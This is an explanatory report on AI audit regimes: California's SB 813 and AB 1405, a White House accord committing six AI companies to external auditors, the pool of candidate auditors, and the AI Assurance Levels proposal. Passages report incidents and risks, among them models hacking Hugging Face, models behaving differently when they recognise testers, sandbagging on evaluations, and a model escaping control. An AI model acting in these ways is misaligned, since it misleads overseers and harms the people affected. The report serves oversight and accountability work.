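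Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and information on each of the agency's published criteria. It must also describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use, and attach whatever documents the agency needs to check all this. The agency can add criteria of its own, but it must at least consider four things:

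1. *Risk assessment*: whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment.
2. *Expertise*: whether it employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical knowledge.
3. *Conflicts of interest*: whether it identifies and manages them. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.
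4. *Independence*: whether it is free of operational or management dependence on that company and its affiliates, and free from their control when it reaches conclusions.

Conflicts of interest and independence are separate tests, and an auditor can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a small laboratory charges Tarn an ordinary fee and owns no Tarn shares, but can run its tests only on computers that Tarn lends it. The laboratory has no financial conflict, but Tarn could end the assessment by taking back the computers. The limit to market rates is also useful, because a fee three times the going rate can make an auditor favor Tarn even with no conditions attached.

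Illinois has similar rules on competence and on fees that depend on the audit's result, but it leaves the developer to judge whether its auditor meets them. In California, a public agency will make that judgment, at least for auditors that apply. But while the agency must "consider" whether an applicant meets the criteria, the law doesn't expressly require it to reject one that doesn't.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take into account failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts that impair independence, inadequate documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor that has worked for several developers may hold descriptions of how to defeat each one's safeguards.

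Every year, each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to its application. It doesn't have to report what it found at any developer, so the state will learn very little about the companies that IVOs examine.

The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 was more ambitious. Under it, a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for safety well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still called the scheme premature. As a result, the agency will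 decide which auditors qualify but will not set standards for the AI systems they audit.

Under a late addition, the agency should, as far as practicable, accept audits prepared under substantially similar requirements elsewhere. This could save developers money. If Tarn has to pay for an Illinois audit anyway, it would benefit from choosing an auditor and a format that California might also accept.

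### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and publishing criteria under it doesn't endorse any AI system. Sen. McNerney, its author, describes it as a voluntary framework. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers, and according to CIO Dive, many businesses already have outside vendors audit their AI systems voluntarily. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

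Suppose a technician is injured after following Heron's advice on storing a solvent, and she sues Tarn for negligence, meaning failure to take reasonable care. Tarn can tell the jury that an auditor examined its controls under a recognised standard. She can answer that the auditor looked at an older version of Heron or never considered laboratory safety, and the jury weighs both arguments.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have given Tarn much more. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the original bill, under which private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI systems, and the weaker version that replaced it.

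| Version | Legal effect | The technician's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | Certification is a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | She loses even if Tarn was careless |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took due care | She must produce evidence that it did not |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence | She and Tarn argue over how much it shows |

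The committee called the original defence "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and owes nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Those were good reasons to drop the defence, because it would have helped a developer most when its certifier had missed something.

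The remaining provision is probably worth less than it sounds. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. On that view, Tarn could have shown the jury a good audit without SB 813, and the provision mainly prevents a dispute about whether the audit is relevant. It also has no effect until the agency identifies some standards. It doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit, and it covers unfavourable audits too, so the technician can use one against Tarn.

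Much will depend on how Tarn responded to the report. If the auditor recommended in March that Tarn restrict Heron's advice on hazardous chemicals, and Tarn had done nothing by the time of the injury in August, the technician's lawyer will use the recommendation as evidence against Tarn. But under SB 813, failure to meet a standard under the law can't create liability on its own.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) warns that lawyers for injured people may call auditors as expert witnesses, or sue them alongside the developer if their work looks incomplete. An auditor aware of this risk will keep better notes and may also write more cautious conclusions.

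### AB 1405: a register that auditors must join

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

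Older summaries describe a narrower law because the bill at first covered only audits that a state statute required (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025). Industry groups pointed out that no statute required any. The final definition depends on what the auditor examines, not on whether the developer had to hire one. If Tarn voluntarily pays someone in 2029 to check whether it is following its framework, which SB 53 requires it to do, that person has to register.

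An external evaluation of Heron's knowledge of biology probably falls outside the definition, because it measures the model rather than Tarn's controls. A test of Heron's filter is harder to classify. If Tarn promises the filter in its framework, the filter is arguably a system that Tarn needs in order to comply with SB 53, and the testers may need to register. Read literally, the ban also covers Tarn's own internal auditors, since it applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this, because the law elsewhere defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. The agency can clarify this by regulation.

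To register, an auditor provides its contact details, its certifications, a list of the California laws under which it works, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also provides an operating procedure that cites the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes all of this except trade secrets the auditor has redacted. The auditor pays an annual fee and must update the entry within 90 days of a material change.

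After a covered audit, the registered auditor must give the developer a report that includes:

- the scope and objectives;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the developer has adopted and followed its own safety rules, so far as they fall within the scope;
- the limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
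- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The item on limitations is the best part of the list, and Illinois has no direct equivalent. If Tarn refuses to let the auditor interview the safety officer, and the gap is material, the report must disclose it. But the report goes only to Tarn, and AB 1405 doesn't require Tarn to publish it or send it to the state, so Tarn could keep an embarrassing report private. The auditor must, however, keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so a court or investigator could still demand them.

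The ten-year rule may also conflict with the Illinois law, which lets a developer stop its auditor from copying or removing documents. An auditor who uses one audit for both states needs an agreement with Tarn about where the supporting papers stay and who controls them.

The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. It may not evaluate its own work, so a consultancy that designed Tarn's release procedure can't audit that procedure. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at Tarn with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on the audit may seek or negotiate a job with Tarn during that work.

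An earlier version also banned auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apply for a job at Tarn days after signing its report. Even if she hadn't discussed the job beforehand, she would know that a harsh report might hurt her chances. Tarn could fix this itself by agreeing in the contract not to hire anyone from the audit team for a year.

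AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards and the report addresses the subjects the law requires. This makes sense for independence, because accountants have long-established rules on it. It is less reassuring for competence, because the exemption also covers the rule that an audit team must collectively have the specialised knowledge for the job. Accountants have a professional duty of competence too, but a developer should still ask who on the team has the technical knowledge the audit needs, such as an understanding of pathogens.

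Any individual can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, but it doesn't have to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register, after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints against accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. This protection is important because a junior analyst may be the only person who knows that the team skipped tests. AB 1405 sets no specific penalty for selling audits without registering.

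### Does a register mislead without standards?

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies made their main objection in 2025, when AB 1405 was a shorter bill. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, they argued that the bill contained almost no identifiable standards and that its audits would give a "false sense of security". They wanted the state to encourage voluntary assessments first and let the field mature.

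The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a supporter quoted in the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, called the bill's requirements "very basic" and a starting point for stronger ones. The committee added that developers' tests of their own systems were equally unregulated. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), Oakland Privacy, another supporter, argues that companies new to audits need one place to compare auditors' experience and qualifications.

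The final law partly addresses the objection. Auditors now have to disclose their standards, state the limits of their work and keep the evidence, so a careful reader can spot a weak auditor. But the agency doesn't test anyone's competence before issuing a registration number. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few are available for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Registered auditors must also display the number on their advertising. The agency's website will carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but many customers will see only the advertisement.

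So the Chamber was right about the danger. Its preferred remedy is less convincing, because audit standards usually develop from auditors' work, and the register will open their methods to criticism. Trade groups also opposed the commission that would have written standards in 2026. The two positions may be consistent, since TechNet, one of those groups, had urged California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. But together they leave developers to judge auditors for themselves for several more years.

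### Questions for a candidate auditor

A developer can use the criteria in both laws without waiting for the agency. Tarn could send these questions to every candidate and keep the written answers in its evidence file.

| Question | Basis in California law | What Tarn should look for |
|---|---|---|
| How would you assess whether Heron helps someone build a biological weapon? | SB 813, risk assessment | A written method, with reasons to think the test predicts real harm |
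| Who will do the work, and what have they tested before? | SB 813, expertise | Names, including subcontractors, that Tarn can put in the contract |
| What else do you sell to us, our investors or our competitors? | Both laws, conflicts | Amounts, and the share of the auditor's income that comes from each |
| Does any payment, including future work, depend on what you find? | SB 813, conflicts | A flat no, and a fee close to what others charge |
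| Could you finish if we withdrew our equipment or staff? | SB 813, independence | Its own tools, or a contract that guarantees access |
| Did you help design anything you would be examining? | AB 1405, own work | A list of past projects for Tarn |
| Has anyone on the team worked here in the past year, or applied to? | AB 1405, employment | A signed statement from each person |
| What will you write if we refuse you a record? | AB 1405, limitations | A sample report that names a refusal |
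| How will you store our material, and who has tried to break in? | SB 813, cybersecurity | A recent outside security test |

The answers will often point to a team instead of a single firm. Say Tarn has two candidates, an accounting firm and a laboratory. The accounting firm has excellent procedures but no biologists. The laboratory has six biologists, but last year it designed the test that Tarn uses to decide whether Heron is safe to release. If the laboratory led the audit, it would be auditing its own test. Tarn could instead have the accounting firm lead the audit and bring in biologists from elsewhere. The laboratory could still run an external evaluation of Heron, as long as nobody presents that as an independent check on the release test.

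Tarn should be suspicious of a candidate that reports no limitations. An auditor that says its method can establish that Heron is safe either has misunderstood the question or is telling Tarn what it wants to hear.

### Registration, designation and licensing

When a state licenses doctors or accountants, it usually checks their qualifications and bars anyone without a licence from practising. California has split these functions between its two laws. AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from covered work, but registration doesn't involve a check of their qualifications. SB 813 provides for that check but doesn't require auditors to pass it before they practise.

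Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious, calling for a study of licensing. The hard question for such a study is when to introduce a licence. A strict licence would keep out incompetent auditors, but while there are only a few competent ones, it could leave developers with two or three to choose from and no way to replace a bad one. TechNet, in its letter opposing SB 813, worried instead about having too many schemes, citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. An auditor who works nationally might have to prove the same expertise to several states in different formats.

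Congress could replace these with a single licence. The Assembly committee describes a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. The IVOs would have access to unredacted material and staff, and would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer complied with it. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

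### Verifying compliance with SB 53

In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues published their guide to implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They see the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify what the companies say. They think California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also ask how detailed a developer's framework should be. This matters a great deal to an auditor, who can check a promise to run 200 named problems before every release but has almost nothing to check in Tarn's promise to "test thoroughly".

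The list of contributors also shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves don't suggest wrongdoing, but a state that wants auditors with deep expertise and no ties to developers will have few people to choose from.

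On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced a bill that would involve the state much more directly with AI developers. It is only a proposal and could change substantially, as SB 813 did before it passed. Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control over AI systems comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) states that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report.

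The bill, AB 1, would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, so Tarn could not shop for a lenient one as it can in Illinois. An evaluator working on site could also notice a change to Heron's filter the week it happened. The drawback is the familiarity that Chiodo warned about, which the state could limit by rotating evaluators between companies. The state would also need enough evaluators it trusts, and the IVOs designated under SB 813 would be an obvious source.

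AB 1 would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so it could cover a well-funded company with hardly any sales. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could then issue emergency orders to contain the incident or make the developer disclose information about it. If an evaluator found during an incident that Tarn had lost control of a model, the state could act on that finding without waiting for an annual report.

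## The White House accord: six companies promise to hire an outside auditor

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence.") On December 3, the six companies agreed to a timetable that gives each of them until December 31 to hire an external auditor. Illinois will not require any developer to hire an auditor before 2028, and California does not require it at all.

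### Four layers and five deadlines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the people in the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems.

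Suppose Tarn had signed. One control might be a program that disconnects Heron if it tries to reach the internet during a test. The internal team would trigger the program occasionally to check that it works. The external auditor would repeat some of those trials and read the log. If the log recorded two failures in October, the board committee would ask who had repaired the program.

The September text had no dates. Stan lists the ones the White House published in December:

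| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

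The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no date by which the controls must be fully working.

The minimum standards are due on January 31, so an auditor who starts on December 31 may have none to audit against for a month. A board committee that meets on January 31 will review compliance the same day the standards are due, almost certainly without an audit report.

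The two documents also describe different jobs for the outsider. Under the September accord, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, which is an audit, while the December statement requires someone "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like repeated external evaluation. A company could claim to have kept its promise by hiring a laboratory to test its models every month, even if the laboratory never saw any of the company's controls.

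### What the companies can decide for themselves

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gaps are real. If Tarn had signed, it could hire the consultancy that designed its monitoring program, ask it to confirm only that a written procedure exists, and announce a favourable result.

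The accord names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's findings. The company doesn't have to publish them or send them to the government, whereas Illinois will require a public summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028, and still meet every date in the table.

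There is also no penalty for breaking the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start.

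The White House defends leaving so much to the companies by arguing that they understand their models best. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). That is a fair reason to let engineers design the controls, but it has little to do with audits, because people hire auditors to check on experts who would gain from a good result. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, made a similar complaint to Curi, saying that the industry's voluntary measures rest only on the companies' "goodwill".

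A signatory that wants its audit taken seriously can settle most of this in the contract. It could list the controls and models in scope, including models that only its own staff use, and set a delivery date. It could also have the auditor report to the board committee so that managers can't edit the findings first.

### What the companies had promised before

Some of the six had already made promises about outside review, usually with conditions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities or safeguards if OpenAI judged that a release warranted it and suitable testers were available. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to require that, in some circumstances, outside experts with no major conflicts of interest review its risk reports with few or no redactions.

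Anthropic and OpenAI both offered more in September. Krywko reports that Amodei's plan would give embedded evaluators about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams have, along with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for reporting incidents publicly, which would use third-party auditors for the more complex cases.

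The accord improves on the older promises in one respect, because a signatory can't decide that this year's models don't warrant an auditor. It is much vaguer about access and publication than Amodei's plan. Even that plan didn't satisfy Chiodo, who told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since nobody should publish instructions for defeating a biological weapons filter. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, made the better objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". One remedy would be to let the auditor state publicly whether it agrees with each redaction.

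### Who could do the job

Six very large companies are looking for auditors in the same month. The candidates fall into four groups, and none of them is strong in every respect.

| | Non-profit evaluators | Testing and security firms | Accounting firms | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI safety | Deep | Strong on software security, uneven elsewhere | Thin, mostly hired in | Deep, especially on weapons |
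| Capacity | Small | Large for security, small for frontier models | Very large | Small, with other duties |
| Experience of auditing organisations | Little | Considerable, mainly on security | The most | Little |
| Clearances and secure sites | Limited | Good at defence contractors | Some, from government work | The best |
| Usual conflicts | Free access and credits; staff who change sides | Other work for the same client | Existing audit and consulting fees | Politics; the state is also a customer |

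*Non-profit evaluators* know the most about how frontier models misbehave. METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transluce has shown that models respond differently to different users. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but has disclosed that they have given it free model access and computing credits, so it still depends on their goodwill.

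Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable defense of the past investigation, but it wouldn't apply to a new one, so METR would be wise to keep that investigator off any future audit of OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do. They are probably right, so a waiting period between employers makes more sense than a permanent ban.

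Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An auditor convinced that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe might be too harsh, just as one who is friendly with OpenAI might be too gentle. A published method and a record of the evidence would help with both problems, since readers could check whether the facts support the conclusion.

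*Commercial testing and security firms* have more people and more experience inspecting companies. Schellman assesses cybersecurity, privacy and AI controls, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. A defence contractor also has staff with security clearances, which matters if the auditor needs classified information to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance but neglect other questions, such as how often a model writes vulnerable software. His firm sells evaluations, but the criticism is plausible because some of today's tests grew out of efforts to market new models.

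The usual conflict of interest for these firms is other work for the same client, such as defending its network. Desai wants assessors to disclose such relationships before they start and someone independent to review the quality of their assessments.

*Accounting firms* have the most practice at examining an organisation, keeping working papers and defending a written opinion. They are already interested in the accord, and EY, one of the four largest, published advice on it for directors in November (Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). EY also sells consulting on risk and cybersecurity, and has audited the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company for years. It could not credibly audit controls it had helped to design, and a dispute with Meta or Google over AI safety could put a much larger financial audit contract at risk.

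Accountants can hire people with the technical knowledge they lack. Desai describes a joint offering from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established type of accountant's report on a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting is a good idea because models change much faster than accounts do. But the tests are for AI agents, so a clean result would not show that a developer had monitored a model properly during training.

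*Government institutes* are the strongest candidates where the evidence is secret. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, where a private evaluator could not lawfully see much of the relevant information. But these bodies test models and have little experience judging whether a company follows its own rules. A developer also can't simply hire one. An American institute has conflicts of interest too, because it belongs to an administration that wants American AI companies to win and whose agencies buy their products.

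Musk proposed that laboratories in the United States and China review each other's models. This would solve the problem of expertise but create a worse one, because each reviewer would profit from a rival's bad report or from seeing its secrets. A former Trump adviser nominated John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, but an audit needs more than one programmer, however good. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because "that role can't be audited" otherwise.

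By that standard, nobody could staff six audits by December 31. By then, a company can appoint a lead auditor with experience of examining organisations, agree on which specialists will join, and start with the controls that already exist. It should also ask how many of the other five companies are using the same people. If three developers hire the same small group of biologists, each may get a third of the attention it expects.

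### Does the profession exist yet?

The opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) criticized the Illinois law for describing "a profession that does not exist". This criticism applies more strongly to the accord, which is less detailed and has an earlier deadline.

Some auditors accept the point and want rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market protects the public, and protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Under the accord, there is a serious risk that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. If one firm offers to interview forty people and another offers to read the policy documents for a quarter of the price, a company can keep its promise by hiring either.

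Desai replies that the assurance profession has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality control in finance, cybersecurity and privacy. That is true of auditing in general, but it doesn't help auditors predict what a model will do, and the methods for that have fallen behind. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. This is no longer visible in newer models, so a tester can't tell as easily whether a model is behaving well because it has recognised a tester. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

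Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being checked. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal a problem before it happens. Both seem right, so an auditor would want samples of real use to check whether the tests were realistic, and deliberate tests to look for dangers that no customer has run into yet.

Weak methods are a poor reason to delay the audit, because some of the most important failures can be found without testing a model. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Duball recounts that, according to company emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor with access to the emails and the staff could have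 found this in the spring without advanced knowledge of machine learning. The accord covers whether a company's controls work, and that depends in large part on whether managers listen to warnings.

### Which federal bodies could use the findings

The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of its leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

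The accord gives the task force no right to see an auditor's report. Faisal writes that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, so it may receive a collective summary. The director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence agencies and can't fine a company for ignoring its auditor.

Other agencies have legal powers that predate the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI. The Justice Department and the FBI could demand an audit report in a criminal investigation, for example if a model had broken into someone's network and the report showed that managers knew it might. The CIA has no police powers inside the United States.

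Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC, which may be the most useful agency because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. Suppose Tarn announced that an independent auditor had confirmed that its controls work, when the auditor had looked at only two of the seven. The FTC could demand the report, compare it with the announcement and bring a case. The Securities and Exchange Commission could do the same if a listed company such as Nvidia misled its investors. A voluntary promise can therefore have legal consequences once a company publicly claims to have kept it. The risk for the public is that a cautious company will say nothing about its audit.

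### The draft Great American AI Act and state audits

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law where the two conflict or where Congress chooses to take over a subject. The accord isn't a law, so it doesn't pre-empt state law. It is also unlikely to count as a federal substitute under the Illinois Act, because it imposes no legal requirements. A signatory that becomes subject to the Illinois audit requirement in January 2028 will still need an audit that meets that requirement.

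The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, would change much more. Licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, which Illinois doesn't require of its auditors. A federal centre would receive their results.

The effect on the state duty would depend on the wording of any pre-emption clause in the final law. If Congress passed the audit rules and left state law alone, a developer would have to undergo both audits, unless the Illinois agency accepted the federal rules as a substitute. If Congress barred states from regulating the safety of frontier models, the Illinois audit requirement would end. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors, not developers, though a federal licence could displace it too.

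Replacing the Illinois audit with the one in the draft would give regulators better evidence, but the draft's audit may not survive negotiations. Legislators in New York and California removed audit clauses from their bills and passed the rest. Congress could do the same while keeping a clause that overrides state laws. The country would then have no compulsory audit of frontier developers, only the accord's promises.

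None of this is close to happening, because the discussion draft is not yet a bill, Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, and Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety. A developer should therefore prepare for Illinois's requirements and use the audit it commissions under the accord as practice. If the audit contract follows the Illinois list of report contents, the company will learn a year early which records it lacks.

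## A proposal for grading audits: the AI Assurance Levels

The laws in Illinois and California and the White House accord don't specify how thorough an audit must be. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that would specify this. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) start at AAL-1, where an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and mostly believes what the company says. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company will cheat whenever it can.

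Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, published the paper as he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes its goal as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. AVERI is a think tank that runs a few pilots but doesn't aim to audit companies routinely. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, would profit from a market for audits, and two of the paper's 48 authors work there.

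### What the auditor would examine

In the paper's definition, an auditor checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require confidential information. The standards matter because a developer can make its claims easy to verify by claiming very little.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

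- *intentional misuse*, such as a customer using Heron to plan a cyberattack;
- *unintended behaviour*, such as Heron deleting a hospital's files while tidying a server;
- *information security*, which includes theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of a model;
- *emergent social phenomena*, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

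They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The list covered every entry except those that involved no frontier AI or caused no very significant harm. By their reading, the California and New York statutes are narrower and leave out the social harms altogether, so Tarn could comply fully with both even if Heron made lonely users worse off.

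The auditor would examine the whole company, to avoid abstraction errors such as missing an unfiltered internal version of Heron. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe product. For example, Heron might refuse a dangerous request in a chat, then carry it out in small steps once Tarn connects it to other software. The auditor would also look beyond the product because of the risk of theft. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

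### The four levels

An *AAL-1* audit offers limited assurance, covers one system, and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of Heron, read its written reasoning, and switch its filters on and off. Tarn supplies an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, and signed statements on matters the auditor can't check, such as how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and asks a few key people who reports to whom. Beyond that, the auditor largely takes Tarn's word. The audit can support a conclusion such as "In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that Heron can guide a novice through growing a pathogen." It can't rule out that a more skilled tester would have found such a sign, or that Tarn has another model that can give this guidance. The authors concede that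 some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

*AAL-2*, or moderate assurance, takes at least months. The auditor gets "gray-box" access, a partial view of the model's inner workings. Tarn hands over its full safety cases, decision records, past incidents, samples of its training and test logs, and records of how it used its chips. The auditor interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product, and reruns a sample of Tarn's tests. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose, and checks that the model on sale is the one examined. The auditor could then report having reproduced Tarn's results and that Tarn had followed its release rules for this version. Most of the evidence is now direct, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody at Tarn is actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit should catch a test that finished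 four days after launch if that release is in the sample, but it would probably miss a secret training run.

At *AAL-3*, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. They have full access to every model, including its weights, and to internal messages about safety, and they watch training runs and releases as they happen. Somebody other than Tarn pays, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. The auditor could report that Tarn had carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size. That conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone convinced that Tarn would exploit any opening still shouldn't rely on that conclusion where the stakes are very high.

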